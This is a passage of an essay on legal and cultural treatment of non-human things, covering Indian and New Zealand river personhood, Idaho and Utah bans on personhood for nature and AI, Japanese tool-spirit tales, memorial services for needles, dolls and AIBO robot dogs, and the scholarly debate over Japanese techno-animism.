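On 20 March 2017, the day the New Zealand Act received royal assent, the High Court of the Indian state of Uttarakhand declared the Ganges and Yamuna rivers to be legal persons. Indian courts have long allowed Hindu deities to own property and to sue through human managers, and the judges extended this idea to the two rivers, which Hindus worship. They thought the rivers were in danger of ceasing to exist, and they wanted to protect the worshippers' faith. They appointed three officials, two of them from Uttarakhand's government, to act as the rivers' parents.

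The state government appealed. Both rivers flow on through other states, where its officials had no authority, and it was unclear who would have to pay if a flood killed people and their families sued the river. The Supreme Court suspended the ruling in July 2017.

New Zealand had settled such questions in advance. Its Act protects the river's spokespeople from personal liability if they act in good faith, and leaves the Crown with liabilities for the riverbed it handed over. The iwi had also spent years negotiating who would speak for the river, whereas the Indian judges picked the officials themselves. The Ganges lacked these arrangements, even though its worshippers may regard it as a person just as sincerely as Whanganui people regard their river as one.

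### Idaho and Utah

Idaho was the first American state to rule out personhood for both nature and AI. Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 720* (2022) denies it to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects". Liebman (2026) reports in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* that the first draft lacked the word "nonhuman", so its ban on personhood for animals could have covered human beings. The draft also put companies' personhood at risk, since they are arguably inanimate objects, and the sponsor, Tammy Nichols, added a sentence to protect them.

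The Utah Legislature followed with a longer list in *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), which forbids courts, agencies and lawmakers from recognising personhood in AI, bodies of water, land, plants, weather and astronomical objects, among other things. The law defines personhood to include the rights and duties of a human individual and of any other legal person. It therefore rules out New Zealand's solution, which gave the river a status more like a company's than a citizen's.

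Earlier laws of this kind concerned only nature. Ohio barred ecosystems from going to court in 2019, after Toledo voters approved a bill of rights for Lake Erie. A federal court struck down the Toledo measure the next year. Florida stopped its local governments from granting rights to natural features in 2020, when residents of one county were seeking rights for two rivers. A 2023 North Dakota bill would have denied personhood to nature, AI and corporations, but legislators amended it into a general definition of "person". More recent proposals have singled out AI. Ohio's House Bill 469, from 2025, would declare AI systems non-sentient, bar them from legal personhood and marriage, and keep people responsible for the harm the systems cause.

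### What the sponsors feared

Nichols told Idaho's legislators that groups were using personhood to stop people from using natural resources, and that the farming industry had raised the matter with her. She thought that giving animals and AI equal rights would devalue human rights. She knew of no such campaign in Idaho and called her bill "proactive". Elsewhere, she said, an orangutan had come to Florida with personhood from another country, and robots at a planned Texas brothel were about to receive workers' rights. Liebman, who directs a university programme on justice for animals, considers such stories apocryphal and thinks they created a moral panic.

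The Idaho Freedom Foundation supported the bill because it believed people have a right to own and control "animals, natural resources and technology". This concern for property explains why rivers and AI appear in the same sentence better than the robot brothel does. They have little in common except that people own or use them and that personhood might limit this. One Idaho senator said he loved his tractor and his car, "but they don't count".

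Inside Climate News' *Utah Legislature Takes Aim at Rights of Nature Movement* reports that activists in Utah were campaigning for the rights of the shrinking Great Salt Lake. Walt Brooks, the sponsor of the state's bill on personhood, accused environmentalists of using personhood as a weapon, and said his bill identified personhood with being human, "and that's it". His colleague Norm Thurston made the more practical objection that the state can already protect animals, and that making them persons would raise many difficulties over guardianship and other things. Experience abroad gives Thurston some support. New Zealand's Parliament needed dozens of sections of law to deal with the guardians, taxes and liabilities of a single river, and the Indian ruling ran into trouble over the same matters.

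### Objections to the bans

Critics in Idaho and Utah pointed out that companies are legal persons but not human. Idaho's Michelle Stennett asked Nichols how she reconciled this with her bill, and Nichols replied only that the bill would not affect companies. A Utah senator, Michael Kennedy, asked how anyone would give a cow a driving licence or the vote. Companies are legal persons without having either, so a cow or a lake could be one too. Liebman argues that lawyers have mostly used "person" for whatever holds legal rights or duties, and that the sponsors confused this meaning with being human.

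Opponents of the Utah bill also said it closed off a way of saving the lake. One called the lake sacred, and another cited a poll in which 60 per cent of Utahns supported a rights-of-nature approach to protecting it. The bill passed by 58 votes to 11 in the House and 19 to 6 in the Senate. In January 2025 the Nonhuman Rights Project, which goes to court on behalf of animals, sued the state, arguing that legislators had dictated legal conclusions that judges should reach. A judge dismissed the case that May as unsuitable for a court to decide, without ruling on whether the law is constitutional.

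Kennedy suggested that the legislature could give the lake a right to function properly without calling it a person. Animals already have some protection of this kind, since a person who is cruel to a cat can be prosecuted even though cats are not legal persons anywhere in the United States. A being can therefore matter morally without being a legal person, and a company can be a legal person even if it doesn't matter for its own sake. Neither ban is evidence about whether a lake, a cow or an AI system can be wronged, and the legislators heard very little about this.

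The bans also treat rivers and AI alike, although people want personhood for them for different reasons. Whanganui Iwi sought recognition for an ancestor after more than a century of losses. Joshua Gellers and a few others argue from the rights of nature to the rights of robots, but Liebman finds two main arguments for AI personhood. One is that a conscious system could suffer and would deserve protection. The other is that a system with legal duties could be answerable for the harm it causes, though its makers might then use it to escape liability, much as shareholders can through a company. That risk is a better reason for caution about AI than any the Idaho sponsors gave, and it hardly applies to a river, which has no maker.

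Idaho's ban on legal personhood for AI may not stop AI systems from exercising legal rights through companies. Liebman cites Linda Halsey's argument that the law conflicts with the personhood of companies that AI systems operate. Such a company could own land and sue people in Idaho, although the AI system that made all its decisions could not.

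## Tool spirits and memorial services for needles in Japan

Shinto regard for nature often rests on a settlement between people and a kami, which people maintain through ritual. Matachi settled with the snake kami of his hillside by planting a stick in the ground to mark a boundary, a much simpler method than the long Act New Zealand's Parliament needed to settle how people should deal with one river. Japanese temples and shrines also hold services for sewing needles, dolls and eyeglasses, which, unlike the snake kami, have no territory to defend.

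### Matachi's successors and the mountain at Fushimi

Matachi founded a line of priests to keep his promise of worship. His shrine was a site without a building. In *The Animation of Nature and the Nature of Animation*, the anthropologist Fabio Gygi explains that people did not yet think of the kami as living at such a site. They invited the kami to the boundary to share in offerings, and by repeating this they turned dangerous neighbours into protectors. The snakes existed before the worship, having already gathered to stop the clearing of land, but worship changed their relationship with the village.

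The arrangement did not bind everyone. Breen and Teeuwen's *A new history of Shinto* quotes a sequel set in the mid-seventh century, when a man named Maro took control of the valley and ordered workers to build a dam and an irrigation pond. The snakes climbed a tree beside the pond and would not leave. Maro demanded to know what sort of deities would resist the emperor's will, and told his labourers to kill every creature they saw. The snakes vanished at once. Breen and Teeuwen read this as a story about conquest, in which Matachi's clan was only as powerful as the local kami it worshipped, and those kami could not withstand the emperor's.

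Maro had made no promise to the snakes, but they could resent what people did to them, and a being that can feel resentment can have a complaint even against a stranger. In the tale, the snakes have a reason to object to the dam but no power to stop it.

Fushimi Inari is a shrine to the kami Inari at the foot of a mountain in southern Kyoto. People worship in its formal buildings and in many private ways on the slopes above. Inari belongs to the mountain but can also travel. In *Things that Believe*, Gygi cites priests who say they can separate a share of Inari's spirit and install it in another shrine, much as one lights a new candle from a burning one. Worshippers leave statues of foxes, the animals associated with Inari. The shrine had committed to burying discarded statues but ran out of space, partly because it does not own the mountain, and it gave some to a library at Columbia University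 in New York. Worshippers at Fushimi owe Inari offerings and correct conduct, including a proper end for sacred objects. These obligations give no guidance on how a mining company should treat a mountain where nobody worships.

### Tools thrown out at New Year

In a medieval tale about **tsukumogami**, or tool specters, household goods have a grievance. Reider (2009), in *Tsukumogami ki 付喪神記 (The Record of Tool Specters)*, translates a version whose narrator begins by quoting an otherwise unknown book. According to this book, tools receive souls after a hundred years and start to trick people. Households throw out their old tools before each New Year so that none reaches that age.

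The story takes place in Kyoto in the 960s. The discarded tools meet and complain that they served their houses faithfully, but instead of being rewarded they now lie in the alleys, where oxen and horses kick them. They decide on revenge. A Buddhist rosary named Ichiren urges them to answer hostility with kindness, and a club called Rough John beats it almost to death. A learned scroll, Professor Classical Chinese Literature, then tells the tools that to become specters, they must empty themselves and trust in a creation god on the lunar New Year's Eve, when yin and yang change places.

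The plan works, and the tools turn into men, women, demons, foxes and wolves. They settle behind Mount Funaoka because animals and people to eat would be harder to find further from the capital. They also drink, dance and write poetry. In one version, a specter rewrites a famous poem about cherry blossom to say that hearts might be at peace in spring if the world had no humans in it. The specters also build a shrine to their creation god, reasoning that without worship they would be no better than trees and rocks.

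During a festival procession the specters run into the Prince Regent, whose amulet bursts into flame and scatters them. The emperor orders a great Buddhist rite, and divine boys fly to the specters' den with burning wheels. The boys offer to spare the specters if they stop harming people and take up Buddhism. The specters go to apologise to Ichiren, now a holy hermit. He tells the club that its beating drove him to leave worldly life, so the club was his teacher. Under his guidance they study the doctrines of Shingon Buddhism, and all become Buddhas.

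The tools are angry about ingratitude, and their complaint does not depend on having souls, since they make it before the transformation, while the professor still calls them inanimate beings. A storyteller needn't be consistent about this, but it affects who is in the wrong. The households discarded the tools before they gained souls, and so did them no wrong if only a thing with a soul can be wronged. But if long service is enough to earn a reward, putting the tools in the alley already wronged them. *The Animation of Nature and the Nature of Animation* adds that the households provoke the specters by throwing things out for fear of them.

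### A spirit in the tool, or the Buddha's body

The narrator ends by attacking the rival "exoteric" schools of Buddhism. Shingon, by contrast, is an "esoteric" school, whose followers use secret rituals passed from master to pupil. Exoteric scholars asked how inanimate objects could have souls. They thought that old tools became specters because demons or deities had possessed them.

Older stories support both sides. In *Animating Objects*, Reider (2009) describes two from a collection from about 1120. In one, an evil spirit possesses an oil pot and kills a sick girl. In the other, the spirit of a copper decanter appears as a man three feet tall and does no harm. Priests and diviners also used objects to carry illness and impurity away from people. In one healing ritual, a priest spoke to a utensil holding food from the patient's meals, told the attached spirits to eat the food and leave,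 and then buried the food. Reider thinks such rites helped people imagine discarded objects as dangerous.

Shingon thinkers held that matter itself is the body of the cosmic Buddha Mahāvairocana, so a tool already has the nature that the other schools thought it would have to get from outside. Kūkai (774–835), who founded the school in Japan, was the first person there to raise the possibility that plants could be saved. The scholar Fabio Rambelli, whom Reider quotes, points out that "plants" in these debates usually stood for everything non-sentient, including things people had made. Other schools also taught that plants could become enlightened, but the narrator boasts that only Shingon teaches that plants and objects can awaken the desire for enlightenment and reach it by their own practice.

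These theories differ on what a careless owner might wrong. If a spirit has moved into an oil pot, someone who smashes the pot may offend the spirit, but the pot is only where it lives. If the pot is part of the Buddha's body, it matters even without a spirit inside, but so do the alley and the stones in it. Like panpsychism, this doctrine applies to too many things to explain why a tool that has served for years deserves more than a pebble. The households' obligation to their tools has to come from that service, which the doctrine doesn't cover.

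The author probably cared less about tools than about readers, who could conclude that if even vengeful pots and clubs can become Buddhas, they have every reason to try. Reider thinks the tale's main purpose was to spread Shingon teaching, and she suspects that priests also hoped to earn money from services for discarded goods. The tale is therefore better evidence of what a preacher thought would hold an audience than of what most people believed about their pots. Still, the copper decanter shows that the idea of an object with its own spirit already existed.

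### Animation as something people do

Modern writers often cite the scroll as proof of an ancient Japanese animism, and some use this animism to explain why robots supposedly trouble people less in Japan. In *The Animation of Nature and the Nature of Animation*, Gygi proposes speaking of **animation** as a practice instead of animism as a belief. He takes the idea from the anthropologist Teri Silvio, who defines animation as projecting human qualities, such as will and personality, into the world by making, perceiving and interacting with things. Animation requires a medium and some technique. It also allows for doubt, play and lying, whereas anthropologists who treat animism as a theory of reality tend to take everything people tell them as a sincere statement of that theory.

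A courtier recorded seeing a set of scrolls about the tool specters at the Imperial Palace in 1485, and Gygi dates the tale to the century before. The painters first drew simple faces on the tools, then gave them limbs and showed them in motion. Readers followed the story by unrolling the pictures a little at a time. Wandering monks performed stories of this kind in public, pointing to pictures and sometimes bringing a lute player. Gygi thinks it plausible that many people learned of the tool specters this way, and he concludes that such performances, more than any native creed, spread the idea around medieval Japan.

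He also finds two ways in which ordinary tools can seem alive. In **docile animation**, a skilled user and a tool work as one, and the user feels the world through it. For example, a seamstress feels the cloth at the point of her needle and stops noticing the needle. In **recalcitrant animation**, a thing seems to have a will of its own because it won't do what its user wants, as when a car breaks down or a shoelace snaps. Students of traditional Japanese arts greet their instruments before and after practice. A swordsman addresses his sword with the same polite request he makes to his teacher, which at least formally allows the sword to refuse. People outside Japan have such experiences too. The Austrian pianist Alfred Brendel insisted on trying out a concert piano beforehand because he said the piano would otherwise play him.

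The scroll joins the two. The tools obey for years and then revolt, and the revolt is what turns them into characters.

Gygi's account explains how people come to feel that a tool is alive, but not whether they owe it anything. The life in the seamstress's needle is her own, so anyone who breaks it injures her, whereas the snapped shoelace has only worn through. Gygi says that showing how people animate things does not debunk the life they find in them, but he does not claim that the things have feelings. His account suits relational respect, since everything in it happens between a person and a thing. A sceptic could accept all of it and still believe they owe the shoelace nothing.

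It also fits the specters' later history better than a theory of unbroken belief does. In comic books of the Edo period (1603–1868), monsters read that people no longer believe in them and try to work out how to become fashionable again. On the Kyoto street where the specters are supposed to have marched, shopkeepers now put out home-made monsters, including traffic cones in costume.

### Needles in tofu

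The word **kuyō** comes from a Sanskrit term for bringing offerings. Buddhists first used it for offerings to the Buddha, his teaching and the community of monks and nuns, but in Japan it now mainly means rites for the dead. Japanese people also hold kuyō for combs, clocks, scissors, shoes, semiconductors and, more recently, robot dogs. Kretschmer reports that services for needles and writing brushes are probably the oldest services for objects, and that nobody has proof of any before the Edo period.

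That makes it harder to trace the services to the scroll or to its doctrine. Buddhists were discussing the enlightenment of plants centuries earlier, apparently without holding funerals for their tools, and people who attend today do not give the doctrine as their reason. Reider, following Rambelli, reads the tale as encouraging such services, but nobody in the tale holds one for a tool, and the owners never apologise to their tools or thank them.

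People in eastern Japan generally hold needle services in February and people in the west in December, both on old holidays when spirits were thought to be about and custom forbade certain kinds of work. Nobody sews on the day of the service. In the past, people might set their tofu and needles adrift on a river or the sea, or push old needles into the soft trunk of a tree in a temple garden. Sensō-ji, a large temple in Tokyo, once kept stone boxes where anyone could drop a needle at any time of year, which also kept people from stepping on old needles. Women used to hand needles and soiled clothing to travelling priests of Awashima, a goddess who healed women's illnesses. Kretschmer sees in this a trace of purification, though people now describe the services as a way of giving thanks. In the twentieth century, professional sewing associations revived the custom and made it a public event.

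Kretschmer attended the service at Sensō-ji in February 1996. Women in kimonos sold candles and incense outside the Awashima hall, and two large blocks of tofu stood on low tables inside. Visitors pushed their needles into the tofu, burned incense and bowed. About ten priests came in chanting and scattered pastel-coloured paper leaves, some of which people later picked up. One priest said the purpose was to thank the needles. He told Kretschmer afterwards that the temple would bury the needles in its grounds, and that this was about reincarnation, not recycling. He expected 600 or 700 visitors, whereas a Japanese ethnologist had described a crowd of 5,000 in 1989.

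Most of the people she spoke to sewed for a living or as a hobby. A young tattooist had brought needles from his work and said he would now come every year. A haiku teacher had come with two pupils to write poems about the occasion. At Shingan-ji, a smaller temple in the city, only about thirty people gathered that year to hear the priest before children from the temple's preschool and their mothers joined them. Shōju-in, which she visited in 1998, had food stalls and felt like a fair.

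Many of the needles at Sensō-ji looked undamaged, though one old woman remembered when people brought broken ones. New needles do not fit the usual explanation that a needle deserves a soft resting place after a hard life. Nurses at a hospital affiliated with the temple offer unused syringe needles because used ones might carry infection. Kretschmer takes the new needles as a sign of how much people want to keep the tradition going. Perhaps people are thanking needles in general, and the ones they place in the tofu represent the rest.

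### Dolls and the smoke they make

Dolls cause more unease than needles. Kretschmer reported in 2000 that the Awashima Kada Shrine in Wakayama was receiving about 300,000 dolls a year. Some lifelike dolls have served as a kind of second body for a child, meant to take on illness and bad luck in the child's place. Gygi found that flea market shoppers were reluctant to buy such dolls because nobody knew what had happened to the first owner. Sellers regarded foreign tourists as the best customers because the tourists would take the dolls somewhere they could do no harm.

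In 2012 he watched the annual service at Shōryakuji, a temple in Nara Prefecture, where sending in a box of dolls cost 5,000 yen. About a hundred people attended. Monks played court music and chanted the Heart Sutra, a short Buddhist scripture, and visitors lit incense in front of the dolls. Everyone then went outside to a pyre beside a small altar, which held a warrior doll, several traditional dolls, a Miffy and a Winnie the Pooh.

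The monks burned wooden sticks on which the owners had written their names, with the dolls set out in front of the fire. They did not burn the dolls themselves because many modern dolls are plastic, and burning them can release dioxin, a poison that the government was trying to reduce. Gygi suggests that this reverses the older rite, in which owners watched their dolls burn. Now the owners' names burn in front of the dolls, which cuts the tie from the owners' side and leaves the dolls as nobody's possessions. The abbot thanked the dolls for teaching people "serenity and gentleness". A disposal company deals with them afterwards. Gygi wondered whether it sold some of them, but he could not find out because the monks were unwilling to discuss it.

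### Gratitude, fear, grief and a proper way to throw things out

People at the needle services usually gave gratitude as their reason, and at a shrine in northern Kyoto participants sing to the needles that they owe them a happy life. But priests and temple leaflets use the same language, so visitors may have been repeating the customary words. Kretschmer warns against sentimentality, since trade groups run these formal events and the thanks may come from duty as much as affection. She puts more weight on the wish for worldly benefits, which can include financial security and success at work.

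The folklorist Tanaka Senichi, whom Gygi cites, argues that behind their gratitude people fear that the spirit of a discarded thing could bring them misfortune. In his view, the service removes the spirit so that they can calmly throw away what is left. This resembles the possession theory that the narrator of the scroll condemned, because it treats the spirit as a separate thing that a priest can remove. The chief priest at Awashima Kada gives Tanaka some support, as he has said that people bring dolls that might do them evil. But Kretschmer heard only one person at the needle services call needles frightening, and that may have been because needles prick. The people Gygi worked with never spoke of spirits living in objects. Tanaka can reply that the fear is latent, but then it is hard to say what evidence would count against him.

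A survey by the social psychologist Ikeuchi Hiromi complicates his view further. She questioned people at a doll service in 2007 and found that the younger ones scored higher on a scale of animist attitudes, which she attributed to television and other popular culture. If she is right, some of the fear at doll services may be new.

Kuyō looks like mourning because it shares its name with rites for dead relatives, its incense is associated with funerals, and burning an object imitates cremation. The painter Tanomura Chikuden (1777–1835) came closest to grieving for his tools. He put up a stone for his worn-out brushes and had his own calligraphy carved on it. He thought of the brushes as an extension of his body, which is an example of Gygi's docile animation, and he was partly mourning his own working life. The women chatting at Sensō-ji showed fewer signs of grief. One woman at Shōryakuji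 had recently lost her mother, but she was businesslike about the dolls, which she didn't want in her modern, Western-style house.

She told Gygi that this was the correct, official way to end their use. Another woman, in her sixties, did not want to leave her dolls to children who might not want them. She called the service an expression of gratitude, but it also eased her guilt about getting rid of something still usable. Gygi saw the same relief outside the services. He went to Fushimi Inari with a woman he calls Noriko, who felt responsible for the trinkets and lucky charms that friends and relatives kept giving her. She left a boxful at the shrine's official disposal place and came away refreshed, proud to have looked after them to the end without burdening anyone. A man named Tomohiro, clearing out his flat, said that Japanese people did not really believe in talismans, yet he would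 not let Gygi open one.

People who deny any belief in spirits still attend the services, and the closure that Gygi found in correct practice explains this better than gratitude, fear or grief. But it can't be the whole explanation. Nobody seeks an official way to discard a cracked bucket, so a doll or a needle must already matter to its owner for some other reason before its disposal becomes a problem. For Noriko, the reason was the sort of person she wanted to be, which is indirect regard. A seamstress may care about her needles because she has worked with them for years. Somebody with a staring doll in a glass case may well be afraid of it, and of the three, only this owner treats the object as something that could take offence.

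### Rites in a country with a waste problem

These customs have not kept Japan free of waste or environmental damage. *The Animation of Nature and the Nature of Animation* draws on the anthropologist Lola Martinez, who argues that the country's landscape suffered while its people were raising nature to an aesthetic ideal. Their attention to framed views and miniature gardens let them overlook the surroundings where they lived. Matachi's settlement protected only the land above one stick, and that protection lasted only until Maro wanted to build a dam.

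The services may even make it easier to throw things away. Allegra Lab's *Heritage out of Control* describes kuyō as a way to show respect for the life of objects while also clearing waste from people's homes, and notes that the Japanese are now reviving the language of post-war thrift in response to mass waste. The scroll also combines respect for tools with acceptance of their disposal. Its narrator never blames households for discarding tools that still work, and one version promises thousands of years without illness to people who put away old things at the year's end and use new ones. Reider reads that version as support for an early consumer culture. Trade associations also have a commercial interest in the services. Tokyo's toy and doll shopkeepers have sponsored a doll service since 1958, and families that have parted with their old dolls in good conscience may be readier to buy new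 ones.

Mathews told people to keep their possessions indefinitely, whereas a kuyō gives them permission to part with them. This difference does not show that the respect is false. People at a needle service are deciding how to part with needles they already own, and they may never have considered how many to buy. It would count against the rites if attendees wasted more than their neighbours, but neither Kretschmer nor Gygi compared the two groups.

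Some organisers have begun to combine the services with reuse. After a kuyō, people may turn old kimonos into bags and tablecloths. When dioxin made burning a problem, the Awashima Kada Shrine decided to purify its plastic dolls and, if their owners agreed, give them to children's charities.

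## Funerals for robot dogs in Japan

At Kōfuku-ji, a 450-year-old Buddhist temple in Isumi, east of Tokyo, the priest Ōi Bungen holds memorial services for broken robot dogs. A repair company then dismantles the dogs and uses their parts to mend others. The organisers do not describe a settled belief about machines, and several scholars doubt that the Japanese as a people hold one. The services are therefore weaker evidence than they seem for **techno-animism**, the claim that people, especially in Japan, extend animist habits of thought to technology.

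### Sony's robot dog and the end of repairs

Sony began selling AIBO in 1999 for 250,000 yen, then more than $2,000. The first 3,000 sold out in 20 minutes, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Japanese now have funerals for robotic pet dogs*, and Sony eventually sold more than 150,000. The name is short for "Artificially Intelligent RoBOt" and sounds like a Japanese word for companion.

AIBO's engineers wanted a robot that seemed alive and was fun. *Toward an Affective Sense of Life*, a 2021 article by White and Katsuno in *Cultural Anthropology*, reports that the engineers rewrote two of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. AIBO still could not harm anyone, but instead of obeying people it had to love its owners, and it could sometimes answer their sloppy talk with something nasty. Its software took it from infancy to adulthood in four stages, and its character depended on how people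 treated it. The engineers considered programming it to die but decided this was a bad idea for an entertainment robot. Sony had aimed AIBO at men in their thirties who liked technology, but women in their fifties and older bought it too. Owners dressed their dogs and met to watch them play.

Sony closed the AIBO division in 2006 and ended repairs in 2014. Norimatsu Nobuyuki, a former Sony employee, runs A-FUN, a firm where veteran engineers took over the repairs. In *AIBOにみる「修理の心得」*, a column on the right attitude to repair, Norimatsu (2025) recalls owners' distress that a dog they had thought immortal would die of an incurable illness. A-FUN concentrates on things that people cannot replace, such as mementos and rare items whose makers no longer supply parts. It calls its AIBO department a hospital. National Geographic's *In Japan, a Buddhist Funeral Service for Robot Dogs* reports that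 customers talked about their dogs' "aching joints", and that the repairs supervisor realised they were describing a family member.

Broken AIBOs were the firm's only source of genuine parts. Norimatsu came to think of them as organ donors and wanted to honour them before his staff took them apart. He had heard Ōi on a local radio programme, and Ōi, who loves technology, agreed to help. They held the first service in January 2015, for 17 dogs according to National Geographic. A photograph in *Japan's Robots* shows a service where the offerings to the dogs were tools.

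Ōi now holds a service whenever about a hundred dogs have accumulated. By April 2018 about 800 had received funerals, according to WAMC's *In Japan, Old Robot Dogs Get a Buddhist Send-Off* (2018), or roughly one in every 190 AIBOs sold. Many of the others may still have been working or have gone to buyers abroad, but the small share is a reason not to assume that Japanese owners normally hold funerals for their AIBOs.

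### What happens at the temple

White attended the sixth service, in April 2018, and counted 109 dogs, while The Jakarta Post's *Fido funeral* (2018) reports 114. The dogs stood on three tiers covered in white linen, facing Ōi and about fifty people. Ōi chanted from the Lotus Sutra, then moved along the row waving prayer beads to free the dogs' spirits from their mechanical bodies. He read a prayer he had written and talked to the guests about what robots can teach people about life. A small humanoid robot called Palro recited the closing sutra, with two robot dogs assisting. A-FUN's employees, who outnumbered the owners, then packed the dogs into boxes and sent them to the workshop for parts.

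Ōi told reporters that "all things have a bit of soul." Norimatsu said he felt that the dogs had souls too. He explained that the firm never removed parts before the funeral, because it first wanted to return the souls to the owners and turn each dog back into a machine whose parts it could use. Deccan Chronicle quotes him on another occasion as saying that owners feel the dogs have souls as long as they are with them. His account resembles the folklorist Tanaka's theory that a kuyō removes the spirit from a discarded object, but in Tanaka's theory the owners fear the spirit, while Norimatsu wanted to return it to them.

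Some owners sent letters with their dogs. One owner was relieved that there would be a prayer. Another had been close to tears when deciding to say goodbye, and asked A-FUN to help other AIBOs.

### Play and feeling

White and Katsuno did their fieldwork among robot engineers, marketers and Buddhist priests who use robots in rituals. They interviewed Ōi several times and translated part of his prayer. At first they tried to sort out the contradictions in what people told them, while the priests laughed and enjoyed the contradictions. Over about a year, the anthropologists learned to relax and join in. They call this "affect as method", which means using their own feelings during fieldwork to understand how other people relate to robots.

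Ōi's prayer and his comments to its translators contain many contradictions. The prayer mentions dynamite, radium and Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, and declares that animate and inanimate things do not differ. It ends by addressing AIBO and the spirit "seemingly" within the machine. The translators chose "seemingly" because the Japanese phrase leaves open whether AIBO has a spirit. Ōi told them he had never understood the Buddhist teaching that mountains, rivers, grasses and trees have the Buddha-nature until AIBO made him feel it. When they pressed him on how a robot dog had taught him this, he smiled and answered, "Divine mercy." Yet he also regarded AIBO as a simulation of life.

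White and Katsuno conclude that people like Ōi have learned to treat a robot as alive, partly in play, while knowing that it is artificial, and have not simply inherited a belief in living objects. White and Katsuno call this feeling amusement, and they found that robot companies deliberately design for it. A technology consultant named Matsunaga told them he thought his possessions had spirits "because I want to think so."

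This fits Ōi and Matsunaga well, but both are enthusiasts who like discussing robots with anthropologists. The authors rely largely on the soft smiles they saw to interpret how people at the service felt. The owner who was close to tears may have felt something nearer to ordinary grief. Sharing Ōi's jokes was a good way to understand him, but it could not show how many owners feel as he does.

Ōi also says in his prayer that this sensibility is particular to the Japanese and could save civilisation from disaster. White and Katsuno do not endorse that claim, but people who write about Japanese robots have long made it.

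### The techno-animism thesis

In 1973 the anthropologist Umesao Tadao told an international design congress in Kyoto that animism was still alive in Japan. He said that the gods, who had once lived in grasses, trees, insects and fish, had now also moved into buildings, machines and tools. He pointed out that people hung New Year decorations on their cars and set rice cakes before their telephones and televisions. The philosopher Kureha (2021), in *日本人とロボット* ("Japanese People and Robots"), traces the thesis back to this speech. The earliest use of the word "techno-animism" that Kureha found is in a 1983 essay by Okuno Takuji, and the American anthropologist Anne Allison made the word widely known in 2006. Another American anthropologist, Jennifer Robertson, attributed this attitude toward machines to Shinto and wrote that robots are living things within the Shinto universe.

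Kitano Naho gave one of the clearest statements of the thesis in 2006. She argued that the Japanese traditionally believed that the sun, the moon, mountains and trees each had a spirit, and later extended this belief to artificial objects. Wright (2021), in *Animism, Rinri, Modernization; the Base of Japanese Robotics*, summarises the rest of her argument. A tool gains its soul when somebody starts to use it, and owners used to inscribe a tool with their name and the date of first use. In 2005 the robot maker Tmsuk took its robot KIYOMORI to a shrine to pray for its success. For Kitano, a tool's spirit consists in its tie to its owner, and she does not claim that the tool is a subject in its own right. She connects this with *rinri*, the Japanese word for ethics, which she interprets as the study of how to keep relationships harmonious. She thinks these attitudes have helped Japan to develop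 and accept social robots.

Kitano's view is therefore a form of relational respect, and it agrees with Norimatsu's remark that the dogs have souls while they are with their owners. But it fits poorly with the history she gives. In that history, the sun and the mountains had spirits whether or not anyone used them, whereas an AIBO still in its box would presumably have no soul. If so, people regard machines differently from nature and have not just extended an old belief to them.

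### Beliefs about what the Japanese believe

Gygi, in *Robot Companions*, calls techno-animism a belief about belief, because it describes what scholars think the Japanese think. He argues that very little is known about early Shinto, and that the peaceful nature religion Robertson describes owes more to Japanese intellectuals of the 1970s to 1990s. He also points out that a robot priest at a Yokohama cemetery, which scholars had cited as an example of Shinto attitudes to machines, was actually a "Buddhist Monk Machine". The people behind it recommended it because it never forgot an anniversary and performed the service free. Japanese factories did hold consecration ceremonies for new robots in the early 1980s, but they stopped as robots became more numerous, which suggests that workers did not think every robot was sacred.

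Gygi's chapter takes its account of AIBO owners from fieldwork by the anthropologist Kubo Akinori. At one meeting an AIBO walked up to a paper screen, looked around and pushed its head through. Its owner put this down to the dog's mischievous personality, though its developers would probably have blamed a sensor. Gygi counts this as recalcitrant animation, like a car breaking down. Even so, the owners Kubo studied did not say that AIBO had life. They found it enigmatic, an impression they had formed by living with a particular robot.

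Some people like robots because they think robots have no inner life. Gygi's friend Jun watched small robots repeatedly fall over in a dance show and found them cuter than children or animals, because they had no ego and needed nothing from anyone. At another event, a disabled person wept with joy when an android named ASUNA kept looking at them, because they knew it was not judging them. Both responses might fade if the robots turned out to have an inner life.

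Gygi also objects to the politics of the thesis. In the 1980s foreign commentators compared the Japanese to robots, and thirty years later described them as friendly animists who welcome robots. He cites Katsuno, who argues that the Japanese state and industry promote an invented tradition of humanoid robots to present the country as the future source of robotics. Gygi connects this with the government's decision to fund nursing robots while resisting immigration. Kureha repeats Robertson's example of the city of Nanto, which in 2011 gave a family register to Paro, a robot seal, although foreigners who have lived in Japan for years cannot have one unless they become citizens.

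Norimatsu believes that the AIBO services and their publicity helped persuade Sony to bring the robot back in 2018. The temple receives donations, though he and Ōi firmly deny that they hold the services for money. The services can be sincere even if they help business, but news coverage that helps sell robots is weak evidence of a national religion.

### Kureha and Takahashi

Kureha distinguishes thinking that a thing has a soul from being friendly to it, two attitudes that supporters of techno-animism treat as one. Someone who hits a faulty television treats it as if it were alive without being friendly to it, and the tool specters of the medieval tale had souls but ate people. Surveys offer some evidence that Japanese people are more willing to attribute souls to objects, but much less evidence that they are unusually friendly to robots.

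He is equally sceptical of the thesis's historical assumption that the Japanese lived in harmony with nature and then extended this friendliness to machines. Historians have found two periods of severe deforestation before industrialisation, and in the later one the forests survived because the government and villages restricted felling and planted trees. Workers may have accepted the factory robots of the 1980s because lifetime employment protected their jobs.

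Kureha worries that praise for techno-animism hides problems in Japanese robotics and leaves affectionate owners open to exploitation. A manufacturer might claim, for example, that a robot has needs that cost money to satisfy. But he thinks treating a robot like an animal is usually harmless. People who behave as though a robot has a mind often deny that it has one when asked, so they are probably playing make-believe. Kureha bases this view on experiments and surveys. White and Katsuno reached a similar view through shared laughter with a priest.

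Takahashi, who writes on animal ethics, agrees that people praise techno-animism too easily, but thinks Kureha has answered the wrong question. In *「人と人以外との倫理」をめぐって* ("On Ethics between Humans and Non-Humans"), Takahashi (2025) accuses both him and the techno-animists of confusing what is with what ought to be. She accepts that animism exists in Japan, and distinguishes three kinds by whether people separate the living from the lifeless, and fantasy from reality, not at all, incompletely or fully. Matsunaga, who knows that he believes in spirits because he wants to, seems to belong in the last group.

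She thinks none of these can be used to decide what people should do. If a person, a dog, a robot, a dandelion and Mars are all the same kind of being, nothing makes people responsible for protecting the others. She had suggested in 2023 that animism, if changed by contact with other ways of thinking, might still contribute to an ethics. Kureha (2023), in *〈証拠に基づくロボット倫理〉の擁護* ("A Defence of Evidence-Based Robot Ethics"), replied that she had misread him and that her new ethics was flawed. In her 2025 article, she answers that evidence can show how people regard robots but cannot show how people should regard them.

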